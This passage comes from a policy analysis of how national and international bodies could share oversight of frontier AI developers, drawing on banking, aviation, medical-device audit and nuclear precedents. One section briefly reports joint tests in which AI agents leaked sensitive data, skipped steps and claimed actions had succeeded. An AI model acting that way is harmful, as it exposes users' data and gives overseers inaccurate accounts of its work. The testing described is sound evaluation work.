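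OpenAI has been regulated under EU data protection law both with and without a lead authority. In March 2023, when it had no EU establishment, any national regulator could act against it. Italy's regulator did, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. OpenAI has since made its Dublin office its main European establishment, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority. This gave the company a single regulator and made it harder for a host authority to act quickly by itself.

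Within the EU, the AI Office's exclusive role in frontier safety makes a lead national authority unnecessary. Internationally, a binding vote among regulators would be much harder to arrange. The GDPR's system depends on a single law, a board that can bind its members, and courts that the board and its members must obey. The US government is very unlikely to let foreign regulators outvote the Commerce Department on OpenAI.

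The design is more plausible among American states, whose laws are similar enough that California could lead an investigation while New York and Illinois kept a right to object. The states' equivalence clauses don't cover one another's rules, and this arrangement would probably require matching statutes or a formal agreement.

Host countries could also share a lead regulator, in the kind of coalition that Hacker and colleagues recommend. Canada, Japan and South Korea could appoint one of their regulators to question a developer for all three, and could threaten to shut the developer out of all three markets if it refused to answer. They would have to work much faster than the GDPR regulators, because a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in 15 months.

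### Certification at home and validation abroad

Aviation authorities divide the work by stage. The authority where the manufacturer is based examines a new aircraft design and issues a type certificate, a formal finding that the design meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus. Before airlines elsewhere can register the aircraft, their own authority must validate the certificate.

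Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, a validating authority concentrates on an aircraft's new or unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. It accepts the home authority's findings on the rest. But it still issues its own approval, and it can ground the aircraft even if the home authority disagrees.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the weakness of relying on the home authority's findings. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and FAA specialists had not fully understood the change. EASA and other authorities had relied on the FAA's findings when they validated the aircraft, so their approvals repeated the FAA's mistake.

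The FAA then invited nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the EU, to review how it had certified the flight controls. Their October 2019 report found that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, which left reviewers little chance of judging its dangers.

Foreign authorities reviewed the repaired aircraft themselves rather than rely on the FAA's findings. EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, reviewed parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS, and sent its own pilots to test the MAX. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA and Canada followed in January 2021, and both let pilots silence a false stall warning in a way the FAA had not authorised. EASA's director said the agency would also examine future American designs more independently. Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees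 who certify their own company's aircraft and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

The European review delayed the MAX's return by about two months but produced an extra safeguard, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. China took far longer, and its airlines did not resume commercial MAX flights until January 2023, during a long trade dispute with Washington. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of that delay came from safety concerns.

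Validation is attractive for AI because a host authority could recheck only the few findings that matter most to it. A European validator might accept an American authority's review of a developer's management but repeat that authority's tests for cyberattack capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute already does the technical part of this job when it tests American models before release, though developers don't need its approval to release them.

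The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Aviation authorities have detailed design rules and decades of accident investigations, while AI evaluators still disagree about what many test results mean. An aircraft's design also stays mostly fixed after certification, and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes, whereas an AI developer can give a model a new tool overnight. A validation agreement would have to define which changes require a new review, and a definition broad enough to be safe might cover nearly every update.

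Validation also depends on evidence that a second authority can reexamine. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for governments to coordinate safety evaluations so that they produce comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence, and to coordinate the checking of developers' commitments over time. A validator could use this evidence, but it would still have no home certificate to validate, because the United States doesn't issue one.

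### One audit for several regulators

Regulators in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) share one inspection of each manufacturer, and each regulator then makes its own decisions. A private auditing organisation visits the manufacturer and examines its quality management system, which covers design, purchasing, production and complaint handling. The auditor checks the system against an international standard and the specific requirements of each participating regulator. According to *Medical Device Single Audit Program* (Bouchra, 2026), around 7,000 manufacturers are certified.

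The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists five members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, which takes part through the FDA. The members use the audit reports differently.

| Member | How it uses the shared audit | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Accepts the report as evidence about the manufacturer | Deciding which devices may enter its market |
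| Brazil | May accept the report in place of its own factory inspection | Registering each device |
| Canada | Requires the certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices | Licensing each device |
| Japan | May skip or reduce its own site visit | Approving devices, and visiting when it has doubts |
| United States | May accept the report in place of a routine inspection | Approving devices, special inspections and checks on products that emit radiation |

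Of the participating countries, Canada relies most on the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). It replaced its own auditing scheme with MDSAP in 2019, and manufacturers of moderate- or high-risk devices now need an MDSAP certificate to get a Canadian licence, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit*. The program is voluntary in the United States.

The regulators put much of their effort into supervising the auditors. Their staff inspect the auditing organisations and watch them work in factories. The FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024) describes how a council of the five regulators runs the program by consensus, with every member taking part in each decision. A council member should be able to assign at least two full-time employees to assess auditors, and it must have confidentiality agreements with all the other members. Each regulator then uses the audit reports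 under its own law.

MDSAP has had no publicly known failure on the scale of BCCI or the 737 MAX. Its main difficulty has been adding new regulators. Its members turned away applicants because combining the rules of five regulators was already so complex, according to the MDSAP Regulatory Authority Council's *Regulatory Authority MDSAP Membership Announcement*. They later created an affiliate tier for regulators that want to use the reports without helping to run the program. South Korea, one of these affiliates, excuses certain factories from an on-site audit and reviews their documents instead, according to Bouchra.

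Affiliates have no vote and must ask the manufacturer for its audit report. A regulator that wants full membership must now spend three years as an affiliate and two more as an observer. The EU has remained an observer, although the European device industry has asked it to join. The members have better evidence that the program works administratively than that it catches problems. The criteria for their three-year pilot concerned whether a shared audit was viable, not the harder question of whether it finds as many dangerous factories as separate inspections would.

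A shared audit seems the most practical of the four designs for checking a developer's internal controls. One auditor could examine how a company secures its weights, handles incidents and approves releases, then report separately on whether it meets the requirements of Illinois, the EU and a future federal regulator. The developer's staff would answer most questions only once. Auditors, who are scarce, would have time to examine each company more deeply or to visit more companies.

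Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels could give regulators a common way to describe such an audit. An authority might accept a report based on months of access and reject one based on three weeks of outside testing. But the medical regulators started with an agreed international standard for quality management. Frontier AI has no comparably settled standard for controlling catastrophic risk, so five governments would have to agree on what the auditor should examine before they could share the result.

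The arrangement also lets the manufacturer choose and pay its auditor. The regulators partly compensate by supervising the auditors closely. AI authorities would have to do the same and also require stricter secrecy, because a thief would gain far more from an audit of a frontier developer than from most device audits.

### Who would do what for a frontier developer

The table shows how the four designs would apply to an American developer with customers in several countries if Congress created a federal supervisor. In the second column, the "members" are authorities that have agreed to bind one another.

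| Task | Home supervision with host safeguards | Lead authority with a vote | Home certificate and host validation | Shared audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each government, above an agreed minimum | One common law for all members | Home authority, with additions by each host | Each government; auditors use a combined checklist |
| Receiving reports | Home authority, which warns hosts of serious problems | Lead authority, which shares them with members | Home authority and the hosts that have approved the model | Each authority |
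| Gaining access | Home authority to the whole company; hosts to local offices | Lead authority | Home authority; hosts for the points they recheck | Private auditor |
| Testing | Home authority | Lead authority | Home authority in full; hosts repeat selected tests | Auditor checks the developer's testing; authorities can run their own tests |
| Judging compliance | Home authority for the company; hosts for local business | Lead authority, unless members outvote it | Home authority, then each host | Each authority, using the same report |
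| Ordering changes or blocking release | Home authority everywhere; each host in its own market | Lead authority for all members | Home authority by refusing a certificate; each host in its own market | Each authority in its own market |
| Penalising | Each authority | Lead authority, subject to the vote | Each authority | Each authority |

A host authority gives up the most power under a system that combines a lead authority with a vote among members, because it normally can't block a release or impose a fine by itself. The GDPR allows a national regulator to act alone in urgent cases, but only for up to three months. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, since a dangerous model could cause harm before members had finished voting.

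Under home supervision, the host authority can still exclude a model but depends heavily on the home authority for the facts. Validation gives the host authority more evidence of its own but takes more of its staff time. A shared audit gives every authority the same facts about the company, but they would learn less from it about a new model's capabilities, since device auditors examine a manufacturer's procedures rather than approve its products.

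Authorities can combine the designs, for example by sharing an audit of the company, repeating a few tests of each important model, and discussing both in a college. The medical regulators already share factory inspections but make separate decisions about devices.

### A home authority may favour its own companies

The cases give host authorities good reason to worry. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI open, Ireland was slow to act against companies that employ thousands of people there, and the FAA left too much to Boeing. The US Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, would also supervise American AI developers under the FRONTIER Act.

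Favouritism is hard to ban, so the reforms mostly gave other authorities earlier information and an independent check. A host authority could ask for the same protections in an AI agreement. The home authority would have to report serious incidents to hosts within days, and hosts could repeat any test they chose, which would give the home authority a reason to do its work well.

A home authority isn't always the more lenient one, however. Its own citizens use the models too, and a US authority would face most of the blame if an American model caused a disaster in America. A host authority may want to slow a foreign competitor, or may overlook a risk because it hopes the developer will build data centres in its country. Requiring both authorities to publish their reasons for blocking or approving a model would make either bias easier to spot.

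### Few authorities have the expertise

Most governments could not carry out a serious audit of a frontier developer even if the developer gave them access. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

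The best argument for relying on another authority's work is that a small country would learn more from a good British or American audit than from a poor one of its own. The World Health Organization applies this reasoning to medical devices, and may shorten or waive its own inspection after a successful shared audit.

But an authority with no specialists can't tell whether the audit it relies on is any good. It needs at least a few people who can question a foreign report and recognise a missing test. The two full-time employees that MDSAP expects of each council member are a useful benchmark. If 12 countries each supplied two AI specialists, a shared team could achieve much more than 12 separate teams of two. It would have 24 people, compared with the 38 who work on AI safety at the EU's AI Office.

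### The two leading developer states are rivals

The United States and China won't accept each other's audits of frontier developers soon, because each would suspect the other of hiding a dangerous capability or using an inspection to steal technology. Bank supervision and the GDPR are of little help as models here, because the participating countries already had much in common.

Aviation is a more relevant but mixed precedent. Chinese airlines fly American aircraft, and a Chinese official helped review the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. But foreign approval can take many years. China's C919 airliner began commercial flights in 2023, and in 2025 EASA's director expected European certification to take another three to six years.

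Most other countries use models from both the United States and China, so they will probably need separate arrangements for each. They can download and test many Chinese models, but to test closed American ones they need the cooperation of the developer and sometimes of the US government.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose dividing responsibilities according to what each party controls, what information it can get and how well it can respond. This principle doesn't depend on friendly relations between the parties. For a frontier developer, it would give the home authority the main responsibility for training and internal models, and host authorities more responsibility for how local businesses use the finished product. The principle is sensible, but it leaves open what a host authority should do when the home authority has control and doesn't use it.

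### What to share and what to keep

Authorities can most safely share work that would produce nearly the same answer whoever did it. One auditor can establish whether a developer kept its safety records, gave its safety staff the authority it promised, and followed its own release procedure, so a host authority doesn't need to ask the same managers the same questions. But it should be able to read the full report and check a sample of the auditor's work.

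Incident reports are also good candidates for sharing, since a warning is no less useful when several authorities read it. The home authority could remove the technical details from each serious report and send it to its partners. The BCCI case shows why the agreement should require this rather than leave it to the home authority's judgement.

Authorities should be more cautious about relying on each other's tests of dangerous capabilities. They can share results to avoid running hundreds of identical tests, but each major host authority should keep the right to repeat some tests and add its own. The home authority may not think to test for local concerns, such as whether a model gives dangerous answers in Korean or can attack equipment that only the host's power grid uses.

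Security findings are the hardest to share. A host authority has an interest in whether thieves could steal a model, but it doesn't need the details of the developer's defences. The home authority or a trusted auditor could share the conclusion, the main weaknesses in general terms and the date by which the developer must fix them. The host would have to accept these findings with less evidence than it would get for others.

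A host authority should be most reluctant to give up the power to decide what risks its public will accept, restrict a model in its market, and fine the developer. Governments can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently. For example, a country with weak hospital networks might delay a model that another country could safely allow.

These powers also help a host authority get information. Boeing had to satisfy EASA about the 737 MAX because European airlines could not fly the aircraft until it did.

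## International certification and joint testing

An international body could assess national regulators on behalf of host authorities that lack the staff to do it themselves, but governments have not created one for AI. Institutes from nine countries and the EU test models together, but their network has no power to audit developers.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

The fullest proposal comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would cover all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. It would operate roughly as follows:

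1. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises its developers.
3. The IAIO checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it. If both are true, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI chips and models to them.

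Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards open but sketch a version with three kinds of licence. One would cover training and releasing any model above a compute threshold, another would cover the company that trains it, and a third would cover any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would send regulators their plans before a large training run, and regulators could check that the run used the declared hardware. No American or European law now in force imposes requirements this strict.

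A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, though the country would still impose any penalties. This would help most where a small country hosts large data centres that its own officials can't inspect.

The plan borrows from three existing bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results. It can't ground anyone's aircraft, but the FAA can bar airlines from a country whose oversight falls short.
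- The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits governments' enforcement of shipping rules. Other countries' ports can detain ships from a country that fails, or turn them away.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' laws against money laundering and whether those laws work in practice. It puts weak performers on public "grey" and "black" lists.

These bodies also help countries improve. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

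The evidence that such bodies work is encouraging but inconclusive. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of this decline. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

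### What a country gains by joining

A country that joins keeps its access to the other members' markets and chips, and gets some assurance that those members aren't attracting developers with lax rules. A country that stays out avoids the cost of regulating, but its developers lose customers in every member country, and this loss grows with the size of the combined market.

International penalties often fail because each government would rather have others impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. They cite research finding that treaties with trade or finance provisions are the most likely to achieve their aims. But this stricter version would be harder to launch, and if one or two large markets left, others could follow.

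The proposed ban on importing goods whose supply chains involved uncertified AI has become less practical since 2023. Programmers and engineers now use AI for so much of their work that a carmaker could hardly prove it had used no uncertified AI. A ban on selling the uncertified models themselves would be much easier to enforce.

A bigger difficulty is that the United States would not qualify today, because it has no federal regulator for frontier developers. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada founded the IAIO without it, their own rules would cut them off from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they would probably suffer before the United States did.

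A milder penalty might work better. Members could let models from certified countries skip part of the host authority's audit and require the full audit for all other models, much as ports subject ships from non-compliant countries to costly inspections. Small host authorities would also not have to assess each foreign regulator themselves.

### Chips as the reward, or inspectors from abroad

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two international designs. The first is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The second is a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield would use the agreement to enforce the agency's standards,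 but governments could adopt either alone.

| | Jurisdictional certification | Chip-linked certification | International inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the international body checks | National laws and regulators | Whether a country follows the agreed safeguards | Developers and data centres |
| Who examines developers | National regulator | National regulator, with international monitoring | International inspectors as well as national regulators |
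| Penalty for failing | Loss of trade in AI products, and perhaps chips | Loss of advanced chips | None of its own, unless linked to chips or the UN Security Council |
| Model | ICAO, IMO and FATF | NPT | IAEA |

Under the chips agreement, only countries that met the agency's safeguards could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield gives good reasons to expect the threat of losing access to work. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a country can't escape the restriction by stockpiling. Many steps in the supply chain each depend on a single company, and those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement therefore needs few members, and it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

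Enforcement would begin with a registry in which chipmakers and cloud companies record every chip transfer. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Officials could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the response, since the response from a chip smuggled from Europe to China would arrive slightly late.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries without chips would resent it. The agreement also has little force against the United States. Nvidia designs its chips there, so although Washington could withhold chips from other countries, it is hard to see who would withhold them from the United States.

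The inspection agency would start by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. It would then monitor data centres remotely, using methods that show whether chips are busy without revealing what they are computing. Inspectors would visit later, and might only check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. These checks could expose a secret training run, but the agency would also have to test the resulting model to find out whether it was dangerous. Belfield treats model testing as a later possibility.

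Trager and colleagues have two objections to copying the IAEA. Under the NPT, the agency verifies declarations only from countries without nuclear weapons, so a close copy might exempt the countries with the most advanced AI. The IAEA also refers violations to the Security Council, where the process is slow and political and both the United States and China have a veto.

### Whether the United States and China would join

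Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and that each might use an international body to learn about the others' companies. To address this, they suggest that the IAIO could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and that it need not belong to the UN. They also think the powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous capabilities away from small groups.

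If that isn't enough, a few countries could start without the others. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even a very partial consensus, perhaps among "just a few major players", could grow through trade incentives. But for the reasons above, the United States would almost have to be one of those players, and even model testing is still voluntary there.

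China's compulsory registration of chatbots brings it closer to qualifying in some ways, though the registration wouldn't satisfy a standard on catastrophic risk. China also takes part in comparable systems in other fields, such as aviation, where it recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Chinese companies and institutes also contributed to the report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which finds clear gaps in how countries exchange risk information and practise joint responses.

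Belfield expects an agency of American allies. He thinks China would probably stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and allied fears of espionage. In 2024 he also assumed that both American parties would keep supporting chip controls. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A country that can buy good chips without certification has less reason to seek it.

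### Judging a regulator without seeing the models

By design, the IAIO would not deal directly with developers. Trager and colleagues describe national regulators as a "firewall" that protects companies' secrets from foreign officials. The IAIO could still learn a lot by checking whether a regulator has the legal power to inspect, employs enough specialists, and has ever made a company change anything.

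The IAIO would have more trouble telling whether the regulator's technical judgements were right. The FAA had the laws, staff and experience that an auditor of regulators would look for, but it still failed to understand a change to the Boeing 737 MAX. An IAIO that checked only institutions, and not models, could certify a regulator that made the same kind of mistake.

Trager and colleagues reply that many useful standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, can be written without secret knowledge. They admit that other standards do require it. To set a compute threshold well, for example, a regulator needs to know how much more a developer can now achieve with the same computing power. The regulator could estimate this from a model's training compute and test scores without learning the developer's methods.

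For harder cases, Trager and colleagues point to how the IAEA handled intelligence after inspectors found secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency let only a few staff see the intelligence, made them sign confidentiality agreements and allowed governments to brief its director privately. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining why it was necessary, though other members might then ignore it. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem. They would also let countries run their own checks of foreign regulators, as the FAA does.

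IAIO staff could also watch a regulator at work, as medical device authorities watch their private auditors in factories. The staff would see some secrets, but far fewer than if they tested every model themselves.

### How fast standards could change

Governments can create an international body quickly when they want to. In 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the structure of an International AI Organization (IAIO) within six months of a global summit. Three years after the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments have not reached such an agreement.

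Keeping the standards current would be harder. ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a new standard, and frontier developers release several models in that time. Trager and colleagues would make the IAIO a private or mixed public and private body so that it could revise standards without a new treaty. The licensing threshold they suggested in 2023, 10^24 training operations, shows why revisions would be necessary. The 33 models that Epoch AI counted two years later were probably all trained with more than ten times as many.

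The IAIO could avoid some of this by certifying procedures instead of test scores. For instance, it might require a regulator to review its compute threshold every six months but let the regulator choose the number. Countries' thresholds could then diverge, but fewer would be badly out of date.

An inspection agency would probably take longer. The IAEA began work in 1957 but didn't agree on its model for thorough inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. He thought monitoring would be a light burden because major new models arrived only every year or two, but they now arrive more often.

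Agreeing on the first set of standards may be the slowest step. Schwab and colleagues found that the 20 jurisdictions they studied cover nearly the same subjects but differ on almost everything else. Seventeen define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold. An IAIO would first have to decide which models its standards would cover.

### The network of national institutes

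The closest thing to an international testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American member institute, CAISI, has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

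Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to align their AI safety research, testing and guidance. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, and stresses that public trust will help people adopt AI. This narrower purpose makes the network less likely to become a regulator.

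The network has run three joint tests:

| Date | What members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of Meta's open-weight models, for general knowledge, invented answers and skill in several languages | A pilot for later joint work |
| February 2025 | Open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages | Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated scoring |
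| July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack skills | Mainly how to run such tests consistently |

Singapore and Japan announced the report on the second test, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025). In the third test, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. The members were studying testing methods rather than rating the models, so the results provide little evidence about whether any particular product is safe. The United States is the only member missing from the list of participants that UK AISI published.

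This work is modest but useful, because if two institutes get different results from the same model after setting up the test differently, neither can rely on the other's result. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. It is voluntary and took the network about 20 months to produce.

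### Agreements between two institutes

Pairs of institutes can work together more closely. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to build a common approach to testing, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a public model. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents would leak data in a realistic workplace. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that leaks often happened because an agent misunderstood the context or invented details, not because of malicious intent. Agents also skipped steps or assumed that an action had succeeded. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models' scores, which is a reason for auditors to be cautious about automating the work.

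These agreements give neither institute a right to see a company's models. Britain lost access in September 2026 despite its partnership with the American institute.

### The UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe

Several wider international processes deal with frontier AI, but none of them can audit a developer.

| Process | What it does | Can it audit anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research on capabilities and risks | No |
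| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses scientific evidence for governments | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments together to discuss policy | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Publishes developers' answers about how they manage risk | No; companies take part voluntarily and the OECD doesn't verify their answers |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binds the countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not companies; members review each country's own reports |

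More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues on their report, which makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. Both groups could help an IAIO decide which risks its standards should cover, but neither has access to developers' private evidence. Governments scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

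Since February 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework to track how developers apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Major developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have submitted reports. An auditor could compare these reports with what it finds inside a company, but on their own they are another form of self-reporting.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States all signed. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's members. Each country must then have its own oversight body and report regularly to a conference of the parties. This is a little like certifying regulators, because governments would examine how other governments enforce a common text. But the convention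 sets no tests for frontier models and lets countries exempt national security work. The conference can question a weak report, but it cannot send inspectors or impose trade penalties.
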